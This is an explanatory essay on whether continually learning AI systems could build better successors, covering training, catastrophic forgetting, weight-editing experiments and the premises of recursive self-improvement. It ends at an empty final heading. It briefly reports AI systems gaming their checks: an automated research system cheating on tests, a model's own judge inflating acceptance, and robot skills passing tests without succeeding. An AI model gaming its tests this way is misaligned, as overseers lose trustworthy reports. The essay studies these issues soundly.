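# Whether AI systems that keep learning could build their own successors, and how gradual the process would be

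## How AI systems are built, and the idea of a machine that builds a better one

Recursive self-improvement is a loop in which an AI system helps to produce a better AI system, which then does the same. The idea goes back at least to the 1950s. It is now a practical concern because AI systems write most of the code inside the companies that build them, according to *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026). In one version of the idea, a system that keeps learning after its release might pick up the skills of an AI researcher on the job, train a better version of itself, and hand the work to that version. Whether this could happen, and whether progress would be gradual or sudden, depends a good deal on how companies make these systems.

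### What training does, and why it stops

Most of the systems at issue are large language models, programs that read and write text and, given the right tools, operate other software. Each is built around a neural network, a long calculation that turns an input into an output using billions of adjustable numbers called weights. The weights start out random, and an automated process called training gradually moves them towards values that make the network useful. Anything a model can do without looking something up comes from its weights.

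The long first stage is pretraining. The network receives a passage from a very large collection of text and assigns a probability to every word (strictly, every fragment of a word) that might come next. The training program then computes the loss *L*, a number that is higher when the network gave less probability to the word that actually came next. For each weight *w*, the program calculates which direction of change would reduce the loss and adjusts the weight slightly in that direction: *w* becomes *w* − η·∂*L*/∂*w*, where η sets the size of the step. After trillions of words, the network has learned grammar, facts, programming and, to some extent, how to reason, because all of these help it predict text.

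Post-training is shorter and shapes skills and behaviour. Developers train the model on examples of good answers and adjust it towards answers that people prefer. In mathematics and coding, they also let the model attempt problems and reinforce the attempts that pass an automatic check. Chan and colleagues credit much of the recent progress in both fields to this kind of training, which does not depend on a supply of human text.

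The developer then releases the model by copying the finished weights onto many servers, so every user gets the same fixed weights. The model can still use information it is given during a session, such as a manual or a correction from the user. This is called in-context learning, and it doesn't change the weights. Developers often add a scaffold, which is software around the model that gives it tools, instructions and files for keeping notes. The notes can outlast the session, but they don't change the weights either.

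Most released models lack continual learning, which means lasting improvement from experience after release. The obstacles are practical, and mathematics doesn't prevent it. Learning takes extra computation on top of answering, and it needs some signal of what the right answer was, which ordinary conversation seldom supplies. A network that trains on a narrow run of new material also tends to lose older skills, because the training changes weights that those skills depend on. And a developer that has tested one set of weights for safety would have to test again after every change.

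### The work that goes into a new model

Substantial improvements in AI mostly come when developers build a new model, which is a large job made up of very different tasks.

The work begins when a researcher chooses a question, such as whether a different internal layout would let the network learn more from the same text, or whether harder practice problems in post-training would improve other skills. Somebody then writes the code to test it and runs the experiment on a small model, because trying every idea at full size would cost far too much. A small gain may be luck or may disappear in a larger model, so researchers have to judge which results to trust, which is a skill in its own right. Meanwhile, other people collect the data, filter out rubbish and duplicates, and build the exercises for post-training.

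Once the plan is settled, the full training run begins. A run can currently last three months or more, according to Chan and colleagues. Engineers watch the loss, replace failed chips, and go back to a saved copy of the weights if the run goes wrong. After post-training, staff test what the model can do and whether it behaves safely, and the company decides whether to release it.

*When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026 by Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, divides this work into engineering and research. Engineering covers writing the code, setting up the computing infrastructure and overseeing the training. Research covers deciding which experiments to run, interpreting the results and picking the next idea. Both kinds of work can also be divided by how much the worker has to decide, and this division matters more for self-improvement. A new employee gets a task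 that someone else has specified, such as fixing a broken button. A more experienced one gets a goal, such as finding out why a network slows down under heavy load, and has to devise the method. The most senior people decide which problems are worth working on. Researchers call this last ability, together with the sense of which results to believe, taste or judgement.

How much AI progress depends on judgement is disputed. Anthropic holds that breakthroughs on the scale of the Transformer, the network design behind today's language models, arrive years apart, and that most progress in between comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it. If that is right, most of the work consists of tasks that can be specified, and a machine could do nearly all of it without being a genius. The rest would still require judgement, and the company acknowledges that it is unclear whether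 current training methods can produce it.

### Software progress and hardware progress

Developers can get a better model by using more and better chips or by making better use of the chips they have. Chan and colleagues call the first a hardware advance and the second a software advance. They define software advances broadly, to include improved algorithms, data, code and training exercises, new approaches to AI, and better management of the research.

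Software advances can speed up AI research sooner than hardware advances can. If a researcher finds a way to run a model with half the computation, the company's existing chips can run twice as many copies, perhaps within days. If those copies do useful research, the research workforce has doubled without any new chips. If an AI system designs a better chip, somebody still has to manufacture it, and build and power the data centre that houses it, before it can speed up research. Chan and colleagues estimate that hardware cycles take years, whereas a company can put an improved AI system to work on research almost immediately.

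"Almost at once" describes how soon a finished system can start work, not how long it takes to make. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, a mathematical study of self-improvement, compares how long different improvement loops take. The loop takes decades for designing a successor to extreme-ultraviolet lithography, the technique that prints the circuits of the most advanced chips, months for designing better pretraining, and can take seconds for designing a better scaffold.

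The loop that takes seconds probably won't produce most of the improvement. Ord considers an agent (a model that acts through tools) that redesigns its own scaffold over and over while the model inside stays the same. He thinks it might find some improvements but would very probably run out of them soon, because the scaffold is only a small part of what makes a system good at research. Loops that change the system more deeply are slower. Repeated post-training of one model is intermediate in both speed and depth, and it can improve a system without waiting for a new pretraining run. Nobody yet knows how far that can go.

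### Good's argument

The idea that machines might take over this work is older than any of the methods just described. Its classic statement is by I. J. Good, a British statistician who had worked with Alan Turing on codebreaking during the Second World War. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, defined such a machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". From there the argument is very short:

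1. An ultraintelligent machine surpasses every human at every intellectual activity.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. So an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can.
4. Those machines could design better ones still, and so on.

Good concluded that there would "unquestionably" be an "intelligence explosion", which would leave human intelligence far behind. He also concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people would ever need to make.

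The argument depends mostly on its final step, in which one system builds a second, the second builds a third, and each is better at building than the one before. Ord points out that this step is only implicit in the famous passage. Good comes close to stating it in his abstract, where he predicts that later machines "will all be designed by ultra-intelligent machines" and declines to guess on what principles. He also expected the first ultra-intelligent machine to contain "vast artificial neural circuitry", which now looks like a good guess. His belief that its designers would first need to understand more about the human brain, or human thought, looks less accurate, because pretraining produces capable networks whose makers only partly understand how they work.

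In a single round of the argument, people build a machine that is a better designer than they are. Given the same resources, that machine should be able to do what they did and more, which means building a machine better than itself. This seems reasonable, provided the first machine was about the best that people could build.

An explosion also requires the gains to hold up from round to round, and the four steps don't guarantee that, so "unquestionably" was too strong. If the second machine is 50% more able than the first, the third is 25% more able than the second, and the gain keeps halving, then every machine designs a better one, as the argument requires, and the chain never ends. But no machine ever reaches 2.4 times the ability of the first. Repetition gives improvement without limit only if the machines get better at finding improvements at least as fast as improvements get harder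 to find.

Good's argument also leaves out time. He wrote about design, and could be read as assuming that a better machine needs only a clever enough designer. A modern model also needs experiments, data, chips and months of training, and superior intelligence does not speed up all of these equally. A series of ever better machines would be a very different event if each took a year to build rather than a day.

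The loop requires only a system that is good at AI research, whereas Good assumed a machine that beats every human at everything. The loop also doesn't have to start from nothing, because technologies have long helped to make their own successors. Better chips, for example, run better software for designing chips. Chan and colleagues observe that AI may differ from earlier technologies in how large a share of the work it could take over. Chip-design software speeds up some of the engineers' tasks and leaves them the rest, but an AI system that could do every task in the pipeline would leave no tasks for engineers.

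### What counts as self-improvement

Ord traces the loop's later name, "recursive self-improvement", to Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk who worked at what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. The glossary of *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001) defines a "seed AI" as one designed for "self-understanding, self-improvement, and recursive self-improvement". It also describes a safety feature that would save the system and halt it if its improvement suddenly accelerated, so Yudkowsky was already concerned about pace. *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013) restates Good's thesis and makes the repetition explicit: a machine builds a smarter version of itself, which then builds one smarter still.

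Cunningham (2026), in *Definitions of Recursive Self-Improvement*, collected the vocabulary of some thirty publications since 1965 and found that most of the terms were coined once and never used again. "Recursive self-improvement" is one of the few that caught on, but people use it to mean different things. Anthropic uses it to mean an AI system designing and developing its own successor with full autonomy, which the company says has not happened and is not inevitable. Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder who co-wrote the company's account, has elsewhere called this the "maximalist" version. He distinguishes it from a "prosaic" version, which Cunningham also records: "a compounding speedup of the productivity of the AI labs themselves".

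Ord uses the term "recursive self-improvement" even more broadly. His usage covers everything from humans doing almost all the work to AI doing all of it, and it applies whether the loop explodes, only multiplies the pace of progress, or fizzles out. Recursive self-improvement has already begun by this definition but not by Anthropic's, so people who disagree about whether it is under way may agree on all the facts.

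The word "self" is also ambiguous. The older idea was of a program that rewrites its own source code. A system today can do that with its scaffold, which is ordinary code. It can do little of this with its weights, because they are billions of numbers that can't be read like a program, and the usual way to improve them is more training. So a system might improve itself by editing its scaffold or by arranging further training for its own weights. It might also train an entirely new network, in which case the "self" that improves is a series of systems, each built by the one before. An edited system mostly keeps what it had learned, while a new network starts from random weights and has to learn everything again, which takes longer.

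The broad sense of the term is more useful here, and it covers both a system that modifies itself and a system that builds another. Either process is recursive if the result is better at producing the next improvement. The term does not settle whether AI systems can come to do all of the work, including the judgement, without people. It also does not settle whether, if they did, each round would bring more or less progress than the last, or how long a round would take.

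## What continual learning is, and how close AI systems are to it

Continual learning is lasting improvement from a system's own experience after release, without a new full training run and without losing earlier skills. A system would need it to pick up an AI researcher's skills on the job. The definition excludes gains that disappear when a session ends and gains from data sets that engineers put together. It also excludes gains at one job that make the system worse at others. Keeping earlier skills is the hardest condition to meet.

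Continual learning in the strict sense also requires the improvement to be in the model's weights. In a looser sense, it requires only that the whole system, including any notes it keeps, gets better at its work. Much of the argument is about whether the looser kind is good enough.

### A month of repairs

Suppose a company has an agent spend a month fixing failed training runs. In the first week, a run's loss jumps, and the agent traces the fault to a damaged file of training text. In the second week, it sees a similar jump and spends an afternoon looking for bad text, but the cause is a failing chip. By the fourth week, a human engineer doing the same work would tell the two faults apart almost at once from the shape of the loss curve. How much the agent retains at the end of the month depends on how its memory works.

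If it has only in-context learning, it keeps everything, including the wasted afternoon, until the session ends or the context window fills up. The context window is the amount of text a model can take into account at once, measured in tokens (words or fragments of words). A window of 128,000 tokens holds about a 300-page book, according to *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?*, an essay arguing that a rapid advance in continual learning may be near. The largest windows hold one to two million tokens, according to *Teaching AI to learn*, from the news publication Transformer. That is still far too little for a month of engineering. *Prosaic Continual Learning*, an essay on how to manage without weight updates, supposes that a large task takes 500,000 tokens and that an agent does ten a day. At that rate, the agent would use 150 million tokens in thirty days, and a two-million-token window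 would hold just over 1% of them. When a session ends, the next one starts with the same weights and an empty window.

An agent can keep some of what it learns in memory files. For example, it can write down that repeated jumps in the loss on one machine usually mean a failing chip, and the scaffold can load that note into every later session. But the agent loses anything it didn't think to write down or couldn't put into words. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* compares such a system to a patient who can't form new memories and relies on diaries and whiteboards.

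Under periodic retraining, the company saves the month's logs and adds them to the training data for a later model. That model's weights may well encode the engineer's skill at reading loss curves. But the agent that did the work gains nothing in the meantime, and engineers decide what goes into the data. Developers can retrain from random weights or continue training an existing model on a mixture of old and new text. *Prosaic Continual Learning* acknowledges that if the gap between updates shrank from months to an hour, the result would be hard to distinguish from continual learning.

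With continual learning proper, each repair slightly changes the agent's weights. On day thirty the agent recognises a failing chip without reading a note about it, and it still writes code and answers chemistry questions as well as it did on day one.

### Why learning something new damages old skills

A company could in principle keep training a model after release. But the same weights serve many skills, and training examples for one skill contain no information about the others, so learning from them can make the model worse at those other skills.

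A network with only two weights can show how learning a new skill damages an old one. Suppose it multiplies its two inputs by the weights *w*₁ and *w*₂ and adds the results. With both weights set to 1, it has learned to answer 2 when the inputs are 1 and 1. Now it has to learn to answer 3 when the inputs are 1 and 0. Because the second input is 0, *w*₂ has no effect on the new answer, so training changes only *w*₁, from 1 to 3. This corrects the new answer but changes the old one to 3 + 1 = 4. The weights 3 and −1 would have given both correct answers, but training didn't find them because the new exercise didn't test the old skill.

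The same thing happens with billions of weights. After a small training step on new material, the loss on an old skill changes by roughly

−η · Σ (∂*L*_old/∂*w*) · (∂*L*_new/∂*w*),

where the sum runs over all the weights. If the old and new skills mostly want the weights to move in the same direction, practice at one helps the other. If they want opposite directions, the sum is negative and the old loss goes up. Pretraining copes with this because it mixes everything together, so that a change which ruins the model's French soon meets a French passage that pushes back. A month of repair logs contains very little French.

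Researchers call this loss of earlier learning catastrophic forgetting because it can be sudden and nearly complete. They first saw it in very small networks more than 35 years ago, according to the publication Transformer, which also reports some evidence that larger language models forget more.

The agent's experience is also hard to learn from, because it often doesn't show which actions helped. Suppose the agent lowers the size of the training steps, replaces a chip and restarts the run, and the run recovers. The new chip alone may have fixed the problem. If so, an automatic update that reinforced all three actions would teach the agent to repeat two that didn't help. Bing Liu, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois Chicago who wrote a textbook on continual learning, told the publication Transformer that current methods still rely on people to feed the model neatly prepared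 data. A system that learned as people do would have to collect data from its own experience and work out what problem it was trying to solve.

A network can also lose the ability to learn new things, which researchers call loss of plasticity. This has several causes. Many networks contain units that output zero whenever their input is below a threshold. If training makes such a unit output zero for every input, small changes to its incoming weights don't affect its output, so training computes no correction for them and the unit keeps outputting zero. Weights also tend to grow over long training, which reduces the effect of each update, and different units can come to perform the same function.

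Shibhansh Dohare and colleagues demonstrated the effect in a 2024 *Nature* paper. They gave a network a long series of tasks, each requiring it to tell two kinds of picture apart. Its accuracy fell from 89% on an early task to 77% on the two-thousandth, about the same as a network with no intermediate layers. Resetting a few of the least useful units from time to time prevented most of the decline. It is less clear how much this matters for large language models.

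The remedies for forgetting and for loss of plasticity conflict, because holding weights fixed protects old skills but leaves less of the network free to learn. Forgetting could ruin the repair agent within its first month, whereas loss of plasticity would be more of a threat after very many rounds of updating.

### Whether notes and longer contexts are enough

Nobody seriously disputes that most released models have frozen weights. The dispute is about how much that matters.

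Dwarkesh Patel, a podcaster who interviews AI researchers, argued in a June 2025 blog post that continual learning matters enormously. He thinks people are useful at work largely because they build up context, examine their own failures and make small improvements as they go. He illustrated this with learning the saxophone. A child normally blows into the instrument, hears how it sounds and adjusts. Suppose instead that the teacher sends each pupil away after the first mistake and writes instructions for the next, who has never held a saxophone. Even if the instructions are superb after a hundred pupils, the next pupil won't be able to play just from reading them. In this analogy, each new session of a language model is a new pupil with a page of notes.

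In a more ordinary example, Patel worked out an improvement to some code with an AI agent, and the agent later undid it because the summary it carried forward had left out the reason for the change. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs Safe Superintelligence, appeared on the podcast some months later and agreed that continual learning is important.

The saxophone analogy is weaker for AI research than for music. Patel's pupil starts with no skill at all, but a model starts each new session already knowing a lot about training runs from its training data. It can also read both the advice from an earlier attempt and the full record of that attempt, which for a failed run is mostly text and numbers. The analogy is strongest for skills that people have but can't explain, and research judgement may well be one of them. If so, notes would preserve the agent's list of known faults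 but lose much of what made it better at finding new ones.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, took a different view in August 2025, saying there was some evidence that continual learning was "not as difficult as it seems". Sholto Douglas, a researcher at the company, predicted a satisfying solution in 2026. Nathan Lambert, a researcher at the Allen Institute for AI, called the topic "the ultimate algorithmic nerd snipe", meaning a puzzle that clever people can't resist and don't need to solve. He expected continued scaling to produce something indistinguishable from human learning anyway.

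*Prosaic Continual Learning* explains how that could work, building on an idea Amodei has discussed on Patel's podcast. When the agent finishes a task, it writes a few short notes that every later session will load, and longer documentation that later sessions can search. If half of a million-token window is set aside for notes and the agent adds 10,000 tokens a day, the space lasts 50 days. By then the developer may have a new model with a longer window, which inherits the notes and compresses them. Developers can also train note-taking by having the model write notes after a task, giving them to a fresh session, and rewarding the model according to how well that session does. Models have had little of this training, which may explain why their notes have been mediocre.

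This is a good answer to Patel's second example, where the agent simply wrote a bad summary, but it doesn't fully answer the first. The essay distinguishes giving a model more information from making it more intelligent, and accepts that under its scheme gains in intelligence come only with the next model. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* makes the related objection that in-context learning probably recombines concepts the model already has, whereas changing the weights could form new ones.

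No decisive experiment supports either side. The obvious one would give two copies of a model the same month of research work, let one keep notes and the other update its weights, and then compare them on new problems. The practical record so far somewhat favours the optimists, since Transformer wrote that models with frozen weights had already "taken over software engineering". But much software engineering comes with tests that show whether the code works, and research often lacks such tests.

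### Letting some of the weights move

Researchers who want to change a model's weights have several ways to limit how much the model forgets. The simplest is to mix old data in with the new, so that training still covers the old skills. This works, but the developer has to keep the old data and pay to train on it again.

Another common method, low-rank adaptation (LoRA), freezes the original weights and trains a small addition to them. If *W* is a table of 4,096 by 4,096 weights, LoRA trains two thin tables, *B* and *A*, and the network uses *W* + *BA*. With thin tables eight numbers wide, LoRA trains about 65,000 numbers, compared with the 16.8 million in *W*. The developer can remove the addition if it causes trouble. Transformer compares LoRA to putting a sticky note in a cookbook, which works for changing a recipe but can't turn the book into a motorcycle repair manual.

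Google researchers have tried building learning into the network itself. Their Titans design, from December 2024, adds a memory network that changes its own weights while the model reads and leaves the main model frozen. The memory network is trained to recall what goes with each piece of input, and larger errors produce larger updates. A decay term gradually erases old material.

The same group's Nested Learning work, from November 2025, divides a network into blocks that update at different speeds. Fast blocks change after every short stretch of text. Slow blocks change rarely, which preserves older knowledge, but they can gradually absorb lessons that keep recurring in the fast blocks. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* describes a test in which a model had to learn to translate two languages with few written sources, Manchu and then Kalamang. With ordinary in-context learning,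 learning Kalamang erased what the model had learned of Manchu. With blocks running at three speeds, the model did nearly as well as when it had only one language to learn.

These results are evidence that the design reduces forgetting, though on a small scale. The largest version of Hope, the model built on this design, had 1.3 billion weights, and other experiments adapted an existing model with 8 billion. Liu told Transformer that the idea was not new and that the researchers were "probably just making the model forget a little bit less". More importantly, he objected that the tests measured how well the model kept memories, not whether it could acquire a skill in real work.

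Other researchers use weight updates to handle long documents. *Learning Long Context at Inference* describes a method in which the model reads 1,000 tokens, measures how badly it predicted them, and adjusts some of the weights in the last quarter of the network before reading on. The original training includes this process, so that the model starts with weights that such adjustments improve. The method compresses a long text into the weights, which falls short of learning to do a job.

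The approach most like studying is SEAL, which Adam Zweiger and colleagues at MIT published in 2025. The model reads a passage and writes its own training material from it, such as a list of implications, and then ordinary training adjusts the weights on that material. The researchers had first used reinforcement learning to train the model to write material it learns well from. They then tested it on questions about the passage without showing it the passage. A model trained on the raw passage got 33.5% right, and one trained on its own material got 47%. The method does add knowledge, since the model answered without the passage. But when the researchers trained it on one passage after another, it still forgot the earlier ones.

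### Models that rewrite weights by hand

In each of two experiments in November 2026, a language model changed a network without training it. The model examined the network's weights, reasoned about what was wrong with the network, and replaced them with new values. The experiments attracted a lot of attention as steps towards self-improvement. How large a step they were depends on whether the edits gave the network new ability or brought out ability it already had.

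Rikiya Takehi and three colleagues at MIT asked GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, to make Qwen3.5-0.8B, a small open model, better at mathematics. Astra had the small model's weights, practice problems, a Python session and a budget of 50 test requests. Franzen (2026) reported in *'Like gene editing for neural networks'* that its best attempt took 20.3 hours, including a service outage. Before the change, when the small model was in thinking mode, where it writes out its reasoning before it answers, it got stuck in loops until it hit the limit of 32,768 tokens on 93% of problems. Astra traced the looping to one pattern of internal activity in two of the network's 24 layers, and changed 131,072 weights, about 0.016% of the total, to counteract it. Afterwards, 33.1% of answers hit the limit, and the score on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, rose from 7.9% to 48.1%.

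Most of the ability behind that apparent sixfold gain in mathematics was there before the edit. With thinking mode off, the unedited model scored 41.0% in Syed's *A Bias in Disguise* (2026). Novaknown's *GPT-6 Astra's 6x Math Gain on Qwen Was a Fix* (2026) cites another re-run, in which it scored 44–52% under the original token limit. Syed also trained 140 of the small model's weights, too few to hold much mathematics, on its own correct answers. With a shorter limit of 4,096 tokens, this raised its score in thinking mode from 15.4% to 39.0%. When the MIT group had Astra edit a different small model that seldom loops, the score rose only from 6.8% to 7.7% at best.

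Kundu (2026), in *Same Fix, Different Weights*, repeated the experiment with Claude Opus 5.5 as the editor and got an even larger gain, from 6.7% to 58.1%. Claude changed quite different weights, making the choice of each next word more random and adjusting the probabilities of the word "Wait" and of the marker that ends the reasoning. If such different changes all stop the model from looping, its mathematical ability was probably intact before the edits. Syed leaves open the possibility that Astra's edit also improved the reasoning itself, since the edited model scored 52.1% in his re-run, above his figure for the model with thinking off. A simpler explanation is that long reasoning helps once the model can finish it.

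In the MIT experiment, a very strong model repaired a very weak one. In *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights*, Fan, He and colleagues (2026) had a model edit itself. They gave the 27-billion-parameter version of Qwen3.5 (parameters are roughly the same as weights) its own weights and its graded answers to practice problems. The model could run code, inspect its internal activity and test a proposed edit against the original model, but the software blocked any form of training. Before the model submitted an edit, the software checked it on reserved problems and let the model decide whether to go ahead.

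In the best of eight sessions, the edited model scored 63.8% on 490 problems it had never seen, against 57.2% for the original. Each problem was answered eight times, so the 6.6-point gain is very unlikely to be luck. The model had only raised one setting by 0.5 in each of 48 layers. Another session gained 4.0 points, and a third gained 0.5, which could be chance. In the other five sessions, the model withdrew its edit or found none worth keeping. Among smaller models of the same family, the 2-billion-parameter version made no edit, and the versions with 4 and 9 billion made edits that broke them.

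Again, the gain seems to come from unlocking ability the model already had. The original model ran out of tokens on 33.6% of its answers, in one case after writing the same sentence 549 times. The best edit cut that share by 7.5 points, slightly more than it raised accuracy, and the second-best cut it by 4.8 points and raised accuracy by 4.0. These results fit a model that could already solve the problems and now more often stops in time to give the answer.

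The improvements also did not compound. Fan and colleagues stress that the accuracy of the model in use rose and never fell over the eight sessions, but every session started from the original weights, so no edit built on an earlier one. Even three unrelated results would come out in ascending order one time in six by chance. In a real test of recursion, the edited model would run the next session on itself, which Fan and colleagues suggest as future work.

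In a further experiment, the researchers overwrote a small part of a copy of the model with random numbers, so that the copy solved nothing. The undamaged model found the fault and brought the copy back to 33.0%, against 58.5% for the original. The diagnosis is impressive and might be useful to an agent that repairs training runs. But the repair also restored ability that the rest of the network still held.

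Editing a network's weights directly can give it a new skill. In *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming* (2026), Astra wrote all 20,486 weights of a network that plays a version of the video game Breakout. The network scored 517, while a trained network of the same design scored 25. Playing Breakout was already a known skill, though, and Kundu found that every control network Claude repaired or wrote from scratch in his own experiments used a textbook method. *IWIBench* (2026) tests the narrower ability to make another model give a chosen new answer without training it. Astra did best, but all of its final edits were to the table that connects the network's internal activity to words, which is closer to changing the word the model outputs than to teaching it a subject.

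Unlike all of these, the repair agent would have to learn a lesson that neither it nor any other model had before the month began, and store it in its weights without losing anything else. SEAL does the first part of this, learning something new, for facts in a short passage. The November experiments show that models can make precise and useful changes to weights, which may be part of the answer, but they didn't test learning from experience in this sense. They fit rather well with a remark in *Prosaic Continual Learning* that a day's work is too little data to teach a model new things reliably, though it might bring out what the model already knows.

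### What companies offer

Public products still mostly use the workarounds. ChatGPT and Claude keep notes about their users outside the weights and load them into new conversations. Google lets business customers adapt its Gemini models with LoRA, using data they supply. In November 2026, Fan and colleagues still described language models as "trained once and frozen". This suggests that Douglas's forecast of a solution in 2026 had not come true in public products, though companies may be using more advanced methods internally.

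Besides forgetting, cost is one reason deployed AI systems don't keep learning. Serving many users from a single set of weights is much cheaper than running a separate model for each, and the saving would largely disappear if every user's copy learned different things. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* therefore predicts that continual learning will first be used where the developer computes an update offline and shares it among many users, or where a large company pays for a model that keeps learning from its own code and documents. An AI laboratory is an example of such a company, and it could use the method before it became cheap enough for everyone else.

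## The argument that a continually learning system could build its successor

Suppose an AI company puts a continually learning agent to work on its own training runs. After some months of repairs, the agent knows a lot about why runs fail, and it begins to suggest changes to the training method. The argument that such an agent could go on to build its successor has five premises:

1. An AI system can keep what it learns on the job.
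2. It can learn AI research in this way.
3. It can pass what it has learned to a successor.
4. The successor is better at AI research, and not only at other tasks.
5. The successor can repeat the process, and so can the systems after it.

If all five premises are true, each system builds a successor that is better at building successors. Like Good's argument, the premises don't determine how large the gains are or how long each round takes. The evidence is weakest on whether the successor would be a better researcher, though much of the debate about continual learning is about whether systems can keep what they learn.

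### Learning AI research on the job

For the argument to work, a lesson has to last only until the next system can use it. The agent doesn't have to store it in its weights, and a note in a file is enough if the agent can put the lesson into words. Patel again argued in *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning* (August 2026) that notes won't let AI systems do whole jobs as well as people. He may well be right, but the loop can begin with smaller lessons, such as how to recognise a failing chip.

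AI research suits a system that learns by doing because many experiments run on a computer and produce a numerical result, with no need to wait for a patient to recover or a crop to ripen. *Frontis-MA1* trained a model with 35 billion parameters specifically to do machine-learning engineering. On MLE-Bench Lite, a set of tasks from data-science competitions, the model beat OpenAI's GPT-5.5 using the coding tool Codex under a fixed budget. It also came close to Kimi K3, a model 80 times its size. So even a fairly small model can learn a good deal of this work through practice. However, the model's developers built the exercises and the scoring, and an agent learning on the job would have to manage without them.

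Research judgement is harder to practise. An agent trying to make a program run faster knows within minutes whether it succeeded, but an agent that drops a line of research after a failed experiment may never find out whether that was a mistake, because nobody runs the experiments that would have come next. *号称人类造的最后一个AI要来了，刷屏全网的RSI是什么* (2026), an article in the Chinese technology publication 爱范儿, identifies such decisions as the harder part of research to automate.

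Having many copies of the system may ease the shortage of examples. A company could run a thousand small projects at once, deliberately continue some that looked hopeless, and train its agents on the results. No human researcher sees how so many abandoned projects would have turned out. This would be expensive, and lessons from small models don't always hold for large ones, but the company could get more examples by buying more computing power.

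### Passing the lessons on

If the successor is the same network with updated weights, it already has whatever the weights contain. But a new network may have more layers or a different internal layout, and then the old network's weight changes don't fit it. *Prosaic Continual Learning* raises this as a drawback of learning in the weights. If a customer's copy of a model has learned the customer's business that way, the customer may have to repeat the training when a new model comes out, whereas notes carry over as they are.

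Developers can pass on skills that the old model can't describe by using distillation, which means training one model to imitate another. The old model works through many problems, and the new one learns to produce the same answers. But imitation alone would mostly produce a model about as capable as the old one, and the argument requires a more capable successor.

*AI 2027*, a scenario that the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors published in April 2025, describes how a developer could use one model to train a better one. The developer first amplifies the old model by using more computation on each problem, then distils the amplified results into a new model. For example, if a model solves a certain kind of problem one time in five, ten independent attempts have a 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89%, chance of producing at least one right answer. A checking program keeps the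 right answers, and the developer trains the next model to reach them at the first attempt. Ten attempts by that model may then solve harder problems, and the cycle can continue.

The method worked for the board game Go, where the rules determine who won, and early versions have worked for mathematics and coding. It depends on being able to recognise a good answer, which is much harder when the answer is a proposal for a research project.

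In a recent experiment at Anthropic, a weaker model helped train a stronger one. According to 爱范儿, Claude Sonnet 5 worked on the alignment of an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, meaning how well Opus's behaviour matched what its developers wanted. In about 60 hours, Sonnet tested more than 50 approaches and settled on about 2,400 training examples, which brought the early Opus close to the released version's score on the chosen tests. A system evidently doesn't have to be more capable than its successor to help train it. But the tests measured behaviour, not research ability, and Anthropic had already reached that score with the released model.

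### A better product or a better researcher

A new model that diagnoses more diseases doesn't contribute to the loop unless it is also better at AI research. Companies do train models to be better at AI research. *递归自我改进（RSI）科普综述* (2026), a survey on the Chinese business site Huxiu (虎嗅网), reports that GPT-5.6 Sol scored 57.9% on OpenAI's index of self-improvement abilities, compared with 41.7% for GPT-5.5. The index covers tasks such as finding faults in research systems, speeding up the low-level programs that run on AI chips, and helping to improve another model. OpenAI hasn't published the full set of tasks or how it weights them, so the size of the gain is hard to interpret.

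The gain also came from a company with many human employees. The argument requires that an AI system's improvements produce a system that is better at making improvements, and this doesn't follow from their producing a better model. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that a change to one component need not improve a system's general research ability. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (July 2026) uses the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy's distinction between weak recursive self-improvement, which raises performance within a fixed method and eventually brings diminishing returns, and strong recursive self-improvement, which raises the ability to improve. The paper concludes that no deployed system had convincingly achieved the strong kind.

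It is easy to confuse improvement in a model with improvement in the research ability of the agent working on it. Suppose the first version of a research agent raises a model's score from 40% to 50%, and the fifth version raises it from 70% to 73%. The fifth version may be the better researcher despite its smaller gain, because it started with a model that was harder to improve. Or the agent may be no better at research than before, and the score may have risen only because it kept working.

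Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion*, describe a swap test that can distinguish these cases. The experimenter gives the earlier and later agents the same starting model and budget, and tests the two models they produce. Among 114 studies of self-improving systems, 26 claimed to have produced a better improver. Of those, 23 reported some related comparison, but only 4 compared the earlier and later improvers from the same starting point with the same budget.

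虎嗅网 reports that AIDE², an automated research system, ran unattended for eight days and produced seven successive improved versions. The gains extended to tasks it hadn't seen, and the system cheated on its tests less often. But nobody has shown that the later versions were better than the earlier ones at making the next improvement.

AI research consists largely of programming and reasoning, so a general improvement in both should help with it. I therefore expect most swap tests on substantially better models to favour the later model.

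 The size of the advantage is much less certain, and the argument depends on it.

### Repeating the step

The gains from improvements to AI training often compound. Willison (2026), a programmer who blogs about AI, quotes a statement, apparently from Anthropic, about "compute multipliers", which get more out of the same computing power. According to the statement, each new multiplier adds to the effect of the earlier ones. Ten improvements of 20% each would together be worth about 6.2 times the computing power (1.2¹⁰). The statement also predicts that Claude will find multipliers entirely by itself, so that their number grows "faster and faster".

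The prediction goes well beyond what was observed. Human researchers have also accumulated improvements for years, without any recursion. Chen and colleagues distinguish accumulation, where tested performance rises from round to round, from compounding, where the gains in the improver themselves grow. An improver that never changes can produce accumulation. To show compounding, experimenters would have to repeat the swap test over several generations and find growing differences.

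Repetition can also go wrong if a system judges its own work. Chen and colleagues cite a study in which a model's own judge accepted more and more of its answers while their accuracy, measured separately, stayed the same. In a robotics study, changes to the robot's skills repeatedly passed their tests, but the robot never succeeded at the task. A successor that inherits a bad test will use it to make its own choices, and so will the next one. Keeping some tests where the system can't see or alter them is an obvious precaution. According to 虎嗅网, hidden tests reduced cheating in AIDE² but didn't eliminate it.

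Some people would add that the loop must run without human direction. Der Spiegel (2026) reported the view of one expert, Yang, that a truly self-learning system would need only the instruction to develop a superintelligence, whereas people still decide which part of the code today's systems should improve. This is a fair objection to calling the present process autonomous. It doesn't rule out repeating the process, because people can keep making those decisions in every round, though this would limit how fast the rounds could go.

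### Three routes to a successor

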